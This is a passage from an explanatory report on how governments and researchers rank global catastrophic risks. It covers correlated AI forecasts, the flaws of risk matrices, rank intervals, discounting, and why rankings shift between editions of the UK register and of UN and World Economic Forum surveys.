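Asking more models helps less than it seems to, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. If *n* estimates have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

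n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. Ten simulated experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. Giving the same model ten different job titles probably does little to lower that correlation. A shared source of information can have the same effect. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Averaging those would mostly mean counting the market again and again, although resemblance alone does not prove that the systems copied it.

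Finally, all these tools favour risks that people already discuss, because those risks have more papers for training a classifier, more news reports and more database entries. If officials rank a risk higher because the tools found so much about it, the publicity can lead to more articles for the next scan to find. A neglected risk may stay near the bottom of the list because too few people have written about it.

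### Checks before relying on a tool

The easiest check is for a body to have the model score each risk several times, publish the spread of scores, and have a person review the risks whose scores vary widely. When the body changes models, it should also rescore old entries, or differences between the models could be mistaken for changes in the risks. MIT plans to reclassify its whole set of incidents with the new model and instructions, and the OECD is applying its current method to events it collected before November 2024.

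To test for order effects, staff can ask the model to compare risk A with risk B, then ask again with the order reversed. If it chooses whichever risk comes first both times, its answers can't be used to rank them. For a list of 24 risks, staff can rotate the list so that each risk appears once in every position, then average each risk's scores. They should also try several equally reasonable descriptions of each risk.

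Hidden test cases show whether a tool works on material that its designers did not use to improve it. The MIT team revised its instructions and measured the improvement on the same ten incidents, so some of the gain may not carry over to others. The team plans to set aside separate incidents for later tests. Small tests also give imprecise estimates of accuracy. If a model gets eight out of ten cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

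Tests built from famous risks will not show whether a tool can find obscure ones. A better test would check whether the tool flags papers on a danger written before it became well known. The model must not have been trained on later text, because that text would reveal which dangers became important.

Reviewers also need to check what the tool rejected, and a random sample is rarely enough. Suppose they had read a random 300 of the 9,343 records that Slattery and colleagues left unread, and found nothing relevant. They could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unread records were relevant, but 1% would be 93 documents, more than twice the 43 that the team first included. Ranking the rejected papers with a different kind of model and reading the top of that list is more likely to find relevant papers that the tool missed, as it did for the missing key paper. Reviewers should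 also read extra papers on subjects with few entries, where one missed document could keep a risk off the list.

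## Where scores claim more precision than the evidence has

Publishing scores can make them look more exact than they are, whether people or software produced them. The Delphi panel's 21.5% probability for AI with dangerous capabilities looks like a measurement, but it is an average of guesses that differed widely. Stating a score or ranking more finely than the evidence allows is called false precision. A risk matrix can also discard information that the scorers had and still produce what looks like a clear ranking.

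### What a risk matrix loses

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. Very different risks often get the same rating, and the matrix can put risks in the wrong order more often than guessing would.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's proof, which needs only four cells. Frequency and severity are each either low or high. Two lows make a low risk, two highs make a high risk, and one of each makes a medium risk. Now suppose that the more severe a hazard is, the less often it happens, so that

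frequency = z − severity.

In this example, both scales run from 0 to 1, the line between low and high is at 0.5, and *z* is 0.75. The size of each risk is its frequency times its severity.

| Severity | Frequency | Size of risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

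Every risk rated low here is larger than every risk rated medium. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing at random and being right half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect the condition behind this result to hold in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, because managers have already worked to make the worst hazards rare. The same pattern often occurs in nature, where small floods and eruptions far outnumber enormous ones.

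*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks, one that loses an ounce five times an hour and another that loses ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ten-pound leak would get a higher severity rating and so rank as the greater risk. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

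Real matrices do not always fail this badly. Vatanpour and colleagues tested one on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, close to the −1 in Cox's proof, yet every medium risk was larger than every low one. The researchers found reversed pairs only after adding four hypothetical hazards based on the trend in the data. The categories were still so broad that the largest "low" risk was 1,000 times the smallest.

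Even the supposedly true sizes in that test depended on judgment, so comparing the matrix with them could reveal its mistakes only if those judgments were sound. The researchers gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, which needs little or no treatment, a severity of 10. TT virus was so much more common that its risk came out 30 times as large as that of HIV. Someone who considered HIV a million times as bad as TT virus, instead of 10,000 times, would rank HIV as the larger risk.

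### Two risks in the British bands

The British register uses finer scales than Cox's four cells, but it can still put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose Risk A has a 4% chance of killing 1,200 people within five years, and Risk B has a 0.15% chance of killing one million. Suppose also that deaths determine the impact score.

In its 2023 register, the UK Government gave the top impact score to any event with more than 1,000 deaths. The thresholds appear unchanged, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition still means up to 200 deaths.

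| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over five years | 4% | 0.15% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,200 | 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 1 |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths | 48 | 1,500 |

A looks worse than B because it has the same impact score and a higher likelihood score, yet B's expected deaths are about 31 times greater. Giving impact more weight would not correct this, because the two impact scores would still be equal.

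The problem comes from the top impact band, not the width of the ordinary ones. Levels 2 to 4 each cover roughly a fivefold range of deaths, but level 5 runs from 1,001 deaths to the whole population, a range of about 67,000 to one. If officials continued in fivefold steps, A would stay at level 5 and B would move up to level 9, which would start at about 625,000 deaths. Adding the likelihood scores would then give A a total of 8 and B a total of 10. Since each step represents a factor of about five, B would look roughly 25 times as large, which is close to the real difference.

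The lowest likelihood band has the opposite problem, because it has no floor. A chance of 0.15% and a chance of one in a billion both score 1. According to an internal document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, officials have used a floor when deciding what to assess, setting aside scenarios with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. The document also gives this threshold as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The error could change which scenarios are assessed, since a three-kilometre asteroid strike, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 10 million, is far too unlikely under the first figure but meets the second.

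Open-ended bands cause the most problems in the corner of the grid for very rare events with enormous death tolls, where most global catastrophic risks belong. They cause few problems in the middle, where most floods and heatwaves belong. An organization that wants to compare global catastrophic risks needs a grid with more rows and columns, or the underlying numbers.

Changing where the top level begins does not solve the problem. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (HSRA, 2026) starts its top level at 5,001 deaths, so 1,200 deaths would be "catastrophic" in the national register but only "significant" in the HSRA. The HSRA also averages its scores for different harms, which counts every step on the scale equally, as the Delphi study's expected severity does.

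### Colours and priority lists

Many organisations colour the cells of a matrix to show what needs action. Red usually means unacceptable, yellow means watch and reduce if possible, and green means acceptable. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for the oil industry, reports that most of the papers its authors examined had assigned the colours inconsistently, with some red cells representing smaller risks than some yellow ones.

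Colours can affect decisions even when they are consistent. A leaflet by the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group that studied risk communication, reports that people favoured changes that moved a risk into a cell of another colour. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. For example, a project that cuts expected deaths from 12 to 9 and moves a risk from yellow to green might look more successful than one that cuts them from 60 to 40 but leaves the risk in red. The Winton Centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

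In Alberta, people who write safety plans for drinking water give each risk numerical scores for frequency and consequence, then multiply them to place the risk on a matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues think this method probably avoids ranking risks worse than random if the numbers are valid. They would keep using risk matrices to start discussions, but not to make decisions.

Even accurate scores can lead to poor spending if officials fund projects in order of score. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that this method fails when the benefits of different projects are uncertain but correlated. Suppose two vaccine projects each have a 50% chance of working, but both depend on the same untested idea, so they succeed or fail together. A third, independent project has a 40% chance. Funding one of the first two and the third gives a 70% chance that at least one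 works, compared with 50% for funding the top two.

### Single numbers for unprecedented events

Publishing a probability avoids the problems of bands, but a single number can make an estimate look more certain than the evidence allows. Beard and colleagues examined 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard, which they define to include the collapse of civilization. They found that researchers often repeat weak estimates when better ones exist. One widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Several sources cite a probability of extinction from a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani. The paper was never published, and Beard and colleagues found no version online, so readers cannot check how Pisani reached the figure.

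The review graded ten methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness for policy, and gave every method a low grade on at least one. "Doomsday arguments", which estimate how long humanity will last from our position in human history, are easy to use but did very badly on the other three. Their results range from a chance of extinction of less than 2.5% in the next 5,100 years to a 20% chance in the next century. Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, did well on everything except ease of use.

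Many of the faults that Beard and colleagues found would be easy to fix. Most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty fairly reliably with a few hours of training, but few researchers who published personal estimates reported doing any. Beard and colleagues attribute the faults to researchers' concern for their reputations, because admitting uncertainty may make them seem less credible and explaining every step gives critics more to attack.

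Seth Baum, who heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), agreed with much of the review but argued that its authors had separated probability too sharply from severity. As Baum explains in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, an event counts as an existential catastrophe only if the harm passes some threshold. The chance of one is therefore

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm passes the threshold, given the event).

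Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century is exactly 10%, and the chance that such a war would end civilization is between 1% and 50%. The chance of a nuclear war that ends civilization is then between 0.1% and 5%. Better evidence about the causes of war would not narrow that fiftyfold range, because the uncertainty is about what survivors could do afterwards. Baum notes that most studies in the review did not estimate the chance that a war would end civilization, so their figures are not chances of collapse.

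Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results were generally the hardest to use, and concluded that good risk analysis has no shortcuts. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but replied that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Both views are probably right, because building a good model of a nuclear war takes years, but anyone who publishes an estimate can add a range and a few sentences of reasoning.

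### When a rough number is good enough

Baum also argued that a number matters only if it could change a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. But most actions cost money, and deciding whether to take them relies on a probability even if nobody states it.

Suppose a programme costs £10 million a year and would halve the yearly chance, *p*, of a disaster that would do £100 billion of damage. It saves more than it costs if

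0.5 × p × £100 billion > £10 million,

which means that *p* must be above 0.02%. A minister who rejects the programme because nobody knows the probability is in effect betting that it is lower than that. If the minister writes the figure down, specialists can say whether they agree.

The calculation also shows how precise the estimate needs to be. If specialists' estimates run from 0.1% to 3%, the programme is worth funding at any of them, so funders don't need to settle the thirtyfold disagreement. If the estimates run from 0.005% to 0.5%, better evidence could change the decision and may be worth paying for.

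The main objection to publishing a number is that people will copy it and leave out the warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord published personal estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* and told readers to take them as orders of magnitude, but a number in a table is much easier to quote than its caveat. This is a better reason to print the uncertainty next to the number than to leave the number out.

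Britain's national register scores Disease X, but UKHSA did not, because it considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. UKHSA does expect such a disease to resemble one of the scenarios it scored. A rough score seems better for a list meant to guide planning, because an unscored risk can drop out of the comparison. But readers should be able to see that the Disease X score has less evidence behind it than the one for coastal flooding.

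### Ways of showing uncertainty

A range shows most directly how far off an estimate might be. UKHSA adds arrows to the matrix for each risk. No arrow means high confidence, an arrow across one cell boundary means moderate confidence, and an arrow across two means low confidence. Because the likelihood bands rise in fivefold steps, a low-confidence score could be wrong by a factor of 25 or more.

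Combining ranges takes some care. Suppose the estimates of Risk B's probability and death toll could each be ten times too high or too low. Multiplying the extremes gives between 15 and 150,000 expected deaths, which includes Risk A's 48. But both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, and Beard and colleagues warn that simply multiplying ranges overstates the uncertainty. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor *k* comes from the separate factors *k*₁ and *k*₂:

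log k = √((log k₁)² + (log k₂)²).

With two factors of ten, *k* is about 26, and the range for B narrows to between 58 and 39,000 expected deaths. That puts B just above A after all. If both estimates rest on the same mistaken assumption, their errors are not independent and the wider range is safer.

Rounding to the nearest power of ten is simpler and shows that the figures are rough. Risk A becomes a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths, or 100 expected deaths. Risk B becomes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, or 1,000 expected deaths. These steps are coarser than the British bands, but they rank the two risks correctly because the scale has no open-ended top or bottom.

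Another option is to grade the evidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses words such as "likely" for probability and separate terms for its confidence in a finding, which it bases on the quality and consistency of the evidence. Beard and colleagues recommend this approach as a model. Grades could show which scores rest on strong evidence, even in a matrix. But they don't show how large the error might be, so they work best alongside a range.

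Words are a poor substitute for numbers. In Leeds University Business School's *Making sense of risk communications*, a social scientist who works with the Met Office, Britain's weather service, says that people vary enormously in how they understand terms such as "unlikely". A 5–25% chance is "highly unlikely" on the standard scale in the 2023 register, but "High" for pandemics in the UK government's 2026 guide. The standard scale also uses "remote chance" for everything up to 5%, so Risk A and Risk B get the same label.

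### What readers understand

Few researchers have tested these formats on readers. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, using the British likelihood bands. (The lead author is Holly Sutherland, not the William Sutherland of the conservation scans.) In the first, 1,426 members of the public saw two flood risks in one of four formats: a matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high end, or a short paragraph of text. They answered eight basic questions and 18 harder ones, such as which of two risks had fallen more.

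The matrices were not always better than plain text. Numbering the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped, because the labels then showed how quickly the scale rises. Making the cells grow with the scale helped less. The British government adopted only this less effective change in its 2023 register, which still numbered the levels 1 to 5.

Training may not remove the difficulty. The same paper cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic ones. The experiments mostly tested the public, so the people who use national risk registers may do better or worse. The experiments also compared matrix designs rather than ways of showing uncertainty. Before relying on arrows or confidence grades, a government could test its own planners with similar questions.

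## Why rankings change when the risks have not

Uncertain scores also make it hard to compare editions of a list. A new panel, question or set of categories can move a risk from the middle to near the top even if the danger has not changed. Readers tend to assume that such a risk has become more dangerous. The United Nations published its second survey of global risks in September 2026. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that biodiversity decline had fallen 17 places in two years on a list of 28, although wildlife had hardly recovered in that time.

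When rankings change but the risks have not, only some of the possible reasons should change a government's plans, so it helps to know which one applies.

### Gaps smaller than the error

In the 2026 Delphi study of AI risks, the five highest scores for expected severity range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. The estimated chances of catastrophe by 2030 differ more, but Saeri and colleagues give wide intervals for them.

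| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

A true figure of 17% or 18% would fit all five intervals. The intervals show roughly how much the averages might have varied if other, similar specialists had answered. Even if the published averages were exactly right, a second panel of the same size would rank weapons and cyberattacks above dangerous capabilities about 45% of the time.

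A rank interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of positions. The economist Magne Mogstad and colleagues published a general method for calculating one in *Inference for Ranks* (2024). It compares the items on a list in pairs. If *a* items are clearly above a given item and *b* are clearly below it, then on a list of *n* items its rank interval runs from

1 + a to n − b.

On a list of 24, an item with two others clearly above it and nine clearly below it could be anywhere from third to 15th.

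It is hard to decide when one score is clearly higher than another. Two scores can differ by more than chance would explain even though their intervals overlap. Dangerous capabilities and false information are 8.7 percentage points apart, and the margin of error on that difference is about 6.6 points, so the gap looks real if only those two risks are compared. But five risks make ten pairs, and checking all ten makes it much more likely that at least one gap will look real by chance. Mogstad and colleagues therefore widen the margins until all the comparisons are reliable together. A simple correction of this kind raises the margin to about 9.5 points, which is larger than the 8.7-point gap, and each of the five risks could then hold any position from first to fifth.

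That calculation is rough because it treats the five sets of answers as independent, when some members rated several of the risks. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could account for this overlap. The ranking would probably be less certain across the full list of 24 risks, which has 276 pairs. If the other intervals are similarly wide, the margin grows to about 13 points. A risk would then have to score below about 9% to be clearly smaller than dangerous capabilities, and 18 of the 24 scored at least 10%.

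Rank intervals are sometimes narrower. When Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to school test results, their conclusions about which countries did best and worst were fairly solid. But the method did not support several well-known findings about which American neighbourhoods do most for children's later incomes.

A rank interval of this kind reflects only chance variation in who answered the survey. With a million respondents the intervals would be very narrow, but the ranking could still change for any of the other reasons.

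### A different question

Saeri and colleagues also asked the panel to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI, which includes using it unsafely, came eighth on that question but 20th by expected severity, even though the risk and the panel were the same.

The two rankings come from slightly different groups, however, because all 272 members could choose any risk as a top concern but rated severity only for risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a member's own field may have come to mind more easily, or that members cared about things the severity scale leaves out. Some members may also have thought of common harms when asked about their concerns. Overreliance, for example, could slightly harm a great many people and still score low on a scale that runs up to a million deaths. Competitive dynamics, by contrast, shared the highest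 severity score but was not among the five most common concerns.

Neither order is wrong, but a journalist could use either to write that experts rank overreliance eighth or 20th among AI risks.

Something like this happened with the UN survey, which measured how important each risk is, how soon it might happen, how closely it connects to other risks, and how unprepared institutions are for it. Large-scale war rose 16 places in imminence, according to Xinhua. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a republished UN News article, reports the 16-place rise without saying that it was in imminence. Much further down, it adds that respondents still rated inaction on climate change as the most important risk. The headline is defensible because war was the only risk in the top six on all four measures, but it is false if the risks are ranked by importance.

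### Assumptions behind the score

People who agree on the question can still disagree about how to calculate the answer. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson demonstrated this with six invented risks in a 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They changed the time horizon from one year to 50, the discount rate from 0% to 3%, and the scenario from a challenging one to the worst case. They also varied the decision rule, the principle for comparing the results. The order of the six risks changed in seven of eight analyses, even though Boyd and Wilson counted only expected deaths.

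The time horizon and discount rate can change a ranking. Suppose Risk X kills 200 people a year on average. Risk Y kills nine people in its first year, 18 in its second, and nine more each year than the year before, as a new technology might while its use spreads. Discounting at 3% makes each death count about 3% less for every year it lies in the future.

| Assumption | Deaths from X | Deaths from Y | Larger risk |
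|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 200 | 9 | X |
| 50 years, no discounting | 10,000 | 11,475 | Y |
| 50 years, discounted at 3% | 5,146 | 4,529 | X |

Under the last assumption, a death in the fiftieth year counts less than a quarter as much as a death today. Economists have reasons for discounting money, but applying the same rate to lives is a moral choice. Boyd and Wilson point out that future generations also have a stake in that choice.

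The decision rule can matter just as much. If X never kills more than 1,000 people in a year and Y has a tiny chance of killing a million, a planner who wants to avoid the worst outcome will rank Y first even when considering only a single year.

Boyd and Wilson invented the risks they ranked, so the figure of seven out of eight does not show how often the ranking in a real register would change. A risk that is far bigger than the rest on every measure will stay first under any reasonable assumption. But many risks are closer together, and readers of a national register rarely learn what a different time horizon would do to the order.

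Boyd and Wilson want governments to debate these assumptions openly, using a free online tool with some parts for experts and others for the public. People would examine the assumptions first, then the factual claims, and only then discuss priorities. This order is sensible because people who already know that a 3% discount rate puts their preferred risk at the top are likely to find reasons to favor that rate.

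The case for involving the public is stronger for choosing a discount rate than for most parts of a risk assessment. Volcanologists know more than other people about eruptions, but they have no special knowledge of how much a death in 2076 should count. However, few people have an opinion about discount rates until they see how each rate changes the ranking. They would need to be informed first, and whoever designs the tool that informs them would have a lot of influence over what they learn.

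### Adding and splitting risks

The order of two risks can depend on whether a third is on the list. Suppose five judges rank three risks. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Each first place earns two points, each second place one and each third place none. B then leads A by seven points to six. If C is taken off the list, A leads B, because three of the five judges rank A above B.

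- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 points

B comes first when the five judges rank A, B and C. If the organisers remove C, the same judges put A ahead of B by three to two, though none of them has changed their mind about A or B. With C on the list, the two judges who prefer B place A two steps below it, while the three who prefer A place B only one step below.

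This scoring system is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Its defenders would say that B deserves to win because no judge puts it last. That may be right, but then the strength of feeling against A shows up only when C is also ranked. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always avoid this problem while also meeting a few other basic conditions, such as not letting one judge decide everything.

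One way to avoid this is to score each risk by itself instead of ranking it against the others. British officials do this, so adding a risk to their register doesn't change the scores of the risks already on it. But the judges then need to use the scale in the same way, which is hard.

Splitting a category can also change the ranking in surveys that ask people to choose from a list. For the 2026 outlook, 18% of the World Economic Forum's respondents selected geoeconomic confrontation and 14% selected state-based armed conflict, which includes civil wars. If the Forum had listed sanctions and trade restrictions separately, and the 18% had divided evenly between them, each would have had 9% and armed conflict would have ranked above both.

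The way the Delphi study divided risks into categories may have affected its ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks was the panel's most common top concern, at 26.8%. Saeri and colleagues admit that this category runs from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. Worries about truth and lies, however, are spread over several categories, including disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared reality (21.6%). A single category covering these two would probably have come first, unless most of the people who chose one also chose the other.

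### Moving a risk to another list

In August 2023, the British government removed climate change and the other chronic risks from its risk register, as Owen reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (2023). Officials had decided that gradual dangers belonged on a different list, not that the climate was safer.

The separate analysis of chronic risks did not appear until July 2025. For almost two years before that, the register included heatwaves and floods but had no entry for the warming that makes them worse.

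The same edition also listed 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, according to *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) by CLTR, a British think tank. The list grew mostly because the government published more of its classified assessment, not because the dangers facing Britain had more than doubled.

Such changes make it risky to draw a trend from several editions of a list. An analyst should follow individual risks whose definitions have stayed the same, and leave out comparisons between editions from before and after a change.

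### New analysis of an old danger

A risk can also deserve a different ranking even though the danger is the same. In 2026, for example, the UK government raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to the top level, although Britain's pipes and reservoirs had not suddenly deteriorated. Further analysis had helped officials learn more about how schools, hospitals and care homes would struggle without water.

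Officials were right to move this risk, but reporting that the risk itself had risen would be misleading. If the new analysis is correct, the earlier score was too low all along, and a graph of the two scores would show an increase that never happened. Statisticians face the same problem with economic growth and revise their old figures, which officials could also do with risk scores.

New analysis is not always better than old. Boyd and Wilson report that the Swiss national assessment put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. The estimate fell because a mathematical study had concluded that the intensity of solar storms declines with time since the last one, not because the Sun had changed. Later evidence from tree rings suggested that large storms might be much more common than scientists had thought.

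On the British scale, those two estimates correspond to five-year chances of about 6% and 0.3%, which are two likelihood bands apart. Each might have been a fair reading of the research at the time. But a change that large suggests the assessors should have published a wide range around both, because readers of the 2020 edition had good reason to expect another revision.

### What people have been worrying about

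The UN and World Economic Forum lists come from opinion surveys, so they are more sensitive to the news than a register based on scenarios. The UN asked 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks, and reports that new pandemics and other biological risks have fallen more in perceived importance since 2024 than any other risk. They are now outside the top ten in every region, according to allAfrica. Two years earlier they were in the top ten in three regions, including Sub-Saharan Africa.

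The UN's explanation is that attention has shifted in the six years since COVID-19. This is plausible, because the historical record gives no reason to worry less about pandemics. Boyd and Wilson cite a calculation that even the official death toll from COVID-19, which is probably too low, makes up 95% of all deaths from disasters so far this century. The British register, which starts from a written scenario, kept pandemics in the same cell of its matrix from 2023 to 2026. Assessors can leave a score unchanged out of laziness as well as sound judgment, but this one seems closer to the evidence.

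War's rise in the rankings is harder to interpret. In the 2024 survey, large-scale war and geopolitical tension both ranked among the top five risks in only one of seven regions, and now both do in six. War may have become more likely, or respondents may have been influenced by two more years of news about fighting. The survey can't separate these effects. About 36% of respondents expect a large-scale war within a year. This could be checked in 2027 if it were meant as a forecast, but the UN presents the results as a snapshot of perceptions.

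The World Economic Forum's survey is a better way to detect the effect of attention, because the same people rank the same risks over two time horizons. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows how environmental risks have moved on the two-year list since the previous edition.

| Risk | Change on the two-year list | Position on the ten-year list |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 2nd to 4th | 1st |
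| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | Down five places | 2nd |
| Critical change to Earth systems | Down seven places | 3rd |

Environmental risks have dominated the ten-year list since 2017, so respondents presumably do not think these dangers have become smaller. The short-term list has followed events much more closely, with infectious disease prominent in 2021 and the cost of living in 2023. Buckup (2026), in *What the Global Risks Report 2026 really says*, attributes the latest change to new shocks competing for attention. The Forum collected its answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025, after months of uncertainty over trade policy, and respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation first.

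Buckup, a managing director at the Forum, also offers a different explanation, which is that some respondents may have moved extreme weather down because it has become so common. It now causes more than $100 billion in insured losses every year, so they may see it as part of normal life and not as something that could trigger a new crisis.

Ranks are relative, so they cannot show on their own which explanation is right. Extreme weather would fall from second to fourth with the same severity score if two other risks overtook it. Severity scores are more informative. An economic downturn, for example, rose eight places to 11th and had the second-largest increase in severity, so respondents must have become more worried about it, not just less worried about the risks ranked near it.

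The UN report cautions that the environmental risks that fell in the ranking have become less visible but no less dangerous, and that issues with less attention often lose funding. A body that cuts disease monitoring because pandemics have dropped down a list could make the next pandemic worse.

### An asteroid whose rating rose and fell

A rating can also change sharply within weeks for good reasons. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was roughly 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to cause a global catastrophe. By late January 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%, and it reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates asteroid danger from 0 to 10. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week, the estimate had fallen below 0.01% and the rating had returned to 0.

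The rise was not a mistake that astronomers later corrected. Early observations left a long strip of space through which the asteroid might pass in 2032, and Earth lay somewhere in the strip. If every position in it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is roughly

Earth's width / length of the strip.

Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. A strip of 1.27 million kilometres gives a 1% chance, and a strip of 410,000 kilometres gives 3.1%. New observations shortened the strip, so the chance rose while Earth was still inside it. Further observations shortened it again and left Earth outside.

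If a probability is sound, people should not expect new evidence to raise or lower it on average. When the chance of impact was about 3%, there was a 97% chance that better observations would eventually lower it by three points and a 3% chance that they would raise it by 97 points, so the expected change was zero. If astronomers had expected the figure to fall on average, they should have lowered it immediately.

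Opinion surveys seem to fail this test. Concern about pandemics rises during a pandemic and fades over the following years, and anyone could have predicted in 2021 that it would fade. Unless the world has become much better prepared, people were either too worried then or are not worried enough now.

Most global catastrophic risks can't be observed as directly as asteroids can with a telescope, so their ratings will never track the evidence as closely. Organisations can still do more to stop ratings from changing for bad reasons.

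### Making a list steadier

The simplest remedy is to group risks into tiers. Putting the Delphi study's top five risks in one tier would remove an order that the data do not support. A funder could then choose among them on other grounds, such as which is cheapest to reduce.

Tiers make the order within each group irrelevant, but a risk near a boundary can still change tiers. Suppose the boundary is 10% and a panel's average has a typical error of 2.5 points, about the same as for dangerous capabilities. If the average across all specialists were exactly 10%, two successive panels would put the risk in different tiers half the time.

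Hysteresis deals with this by setting a higher threshold for entering a tier than for staying in it. A thermostat works similarly, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one so that it does not keep switching. The table shows an imaginary risk over six editions of a list, first with a single threshold at 10%, then with a rule that the risk enters the upper tier at 15% and leaves below 5%.

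| Edition | Estimate | Tier with a single line | Tier with hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | Lower | Lower |
| 2 | 11% | Upper | Lower |
| 3 | 9.5% | Lower | Lower |
| 4 | 16% | Upper | Upper |
| 5 | 9% | Lower | Upper |
| 6 | 4% | Lower | Lower |

The risk changes tier four times under the single line and twice with hysteresis. The gap between the two thresholds should depend on the size of the error. With a typical error of 2.5 points, a risk that really belongs at 10% would reach 15% by chance in about one edition in 44.

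The drawback is that a risk's tier depends partly on its past. In the fifth edition, this risk is in the upper tier at 9%, while another that has always been at 9% is in the lower tier, which a minister may find hard to defend. The rule also delays the response to a danger that really has grown from 9% to 14%. For catastrophes, a late warning is usually worse than a false alarm, so the entry threshold should be close to the line and the exit threshold well below it. An organisation might let risks in at 11% and keep them until they fall below 5%, accepting some false alarms.

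Hysteresis also makes no sense when each change in a rating comes from direct measurement. There was no reason to wait for a second assessment before raising the rating of the asteroid 2024 YR4, or to keep the rating high once observations showed that it would miss Earth.

A body that wants to rank risks but admit how uncertain the order is could publish rank intervals, printing "1st to 5th" beside a risk instead of "1st". To cover more than sampling error, it could recalculate the list under several reasonable sets of assumptions, as Boyd and Wilson did, and print each risk's highest and lowest positions. Many intervals would be so wide that the list would look useless for choosing between neighbouring risks, and some readers would ignore the intervals and quote the midpoint. But the intervals would also show whether a risk stays in the top three under every set of assumptions, which is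 useful to know and which a plain ranking cannot show.

None of these methods explains why a risk moved, so the body has to publish its reasons, ideally with the old and new scores side by side. When the ranking method changes, the body can also apply the new method to the previous edition's evidence. Suppose a risk rose from sixth to second, but the new method would have ranked it third last time. The change in method then accounts for three of the four places, and new evidence accounts for the other. This extra work is needed only in years when the method changes.

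The UK government's general reasons for the changes in its 2026 register include changes in the risks themselves, a better understanding of them, and its own efforts to make the country more resilient. If it attached one of those reasons to each entry that moved, readers could see that the water score rose because of better understanding. Some people would still miss the explanation. The 2023 register explained why chronic risks had been removed, but the headline was still that the government had dropped climate change. Officials might have made the change harder to misread by keeping the climate change entry, leaving its score blank and adding a line about where they would assess it.

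## How public and expert rankings differ, and what deliberation changes

A ranking can also depend on who draws it up. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems for *Unfinished Business* (1987). Their ranking differed sharply from the public's, and the agency's priorities were closer to the public's ranking than to the staff's.

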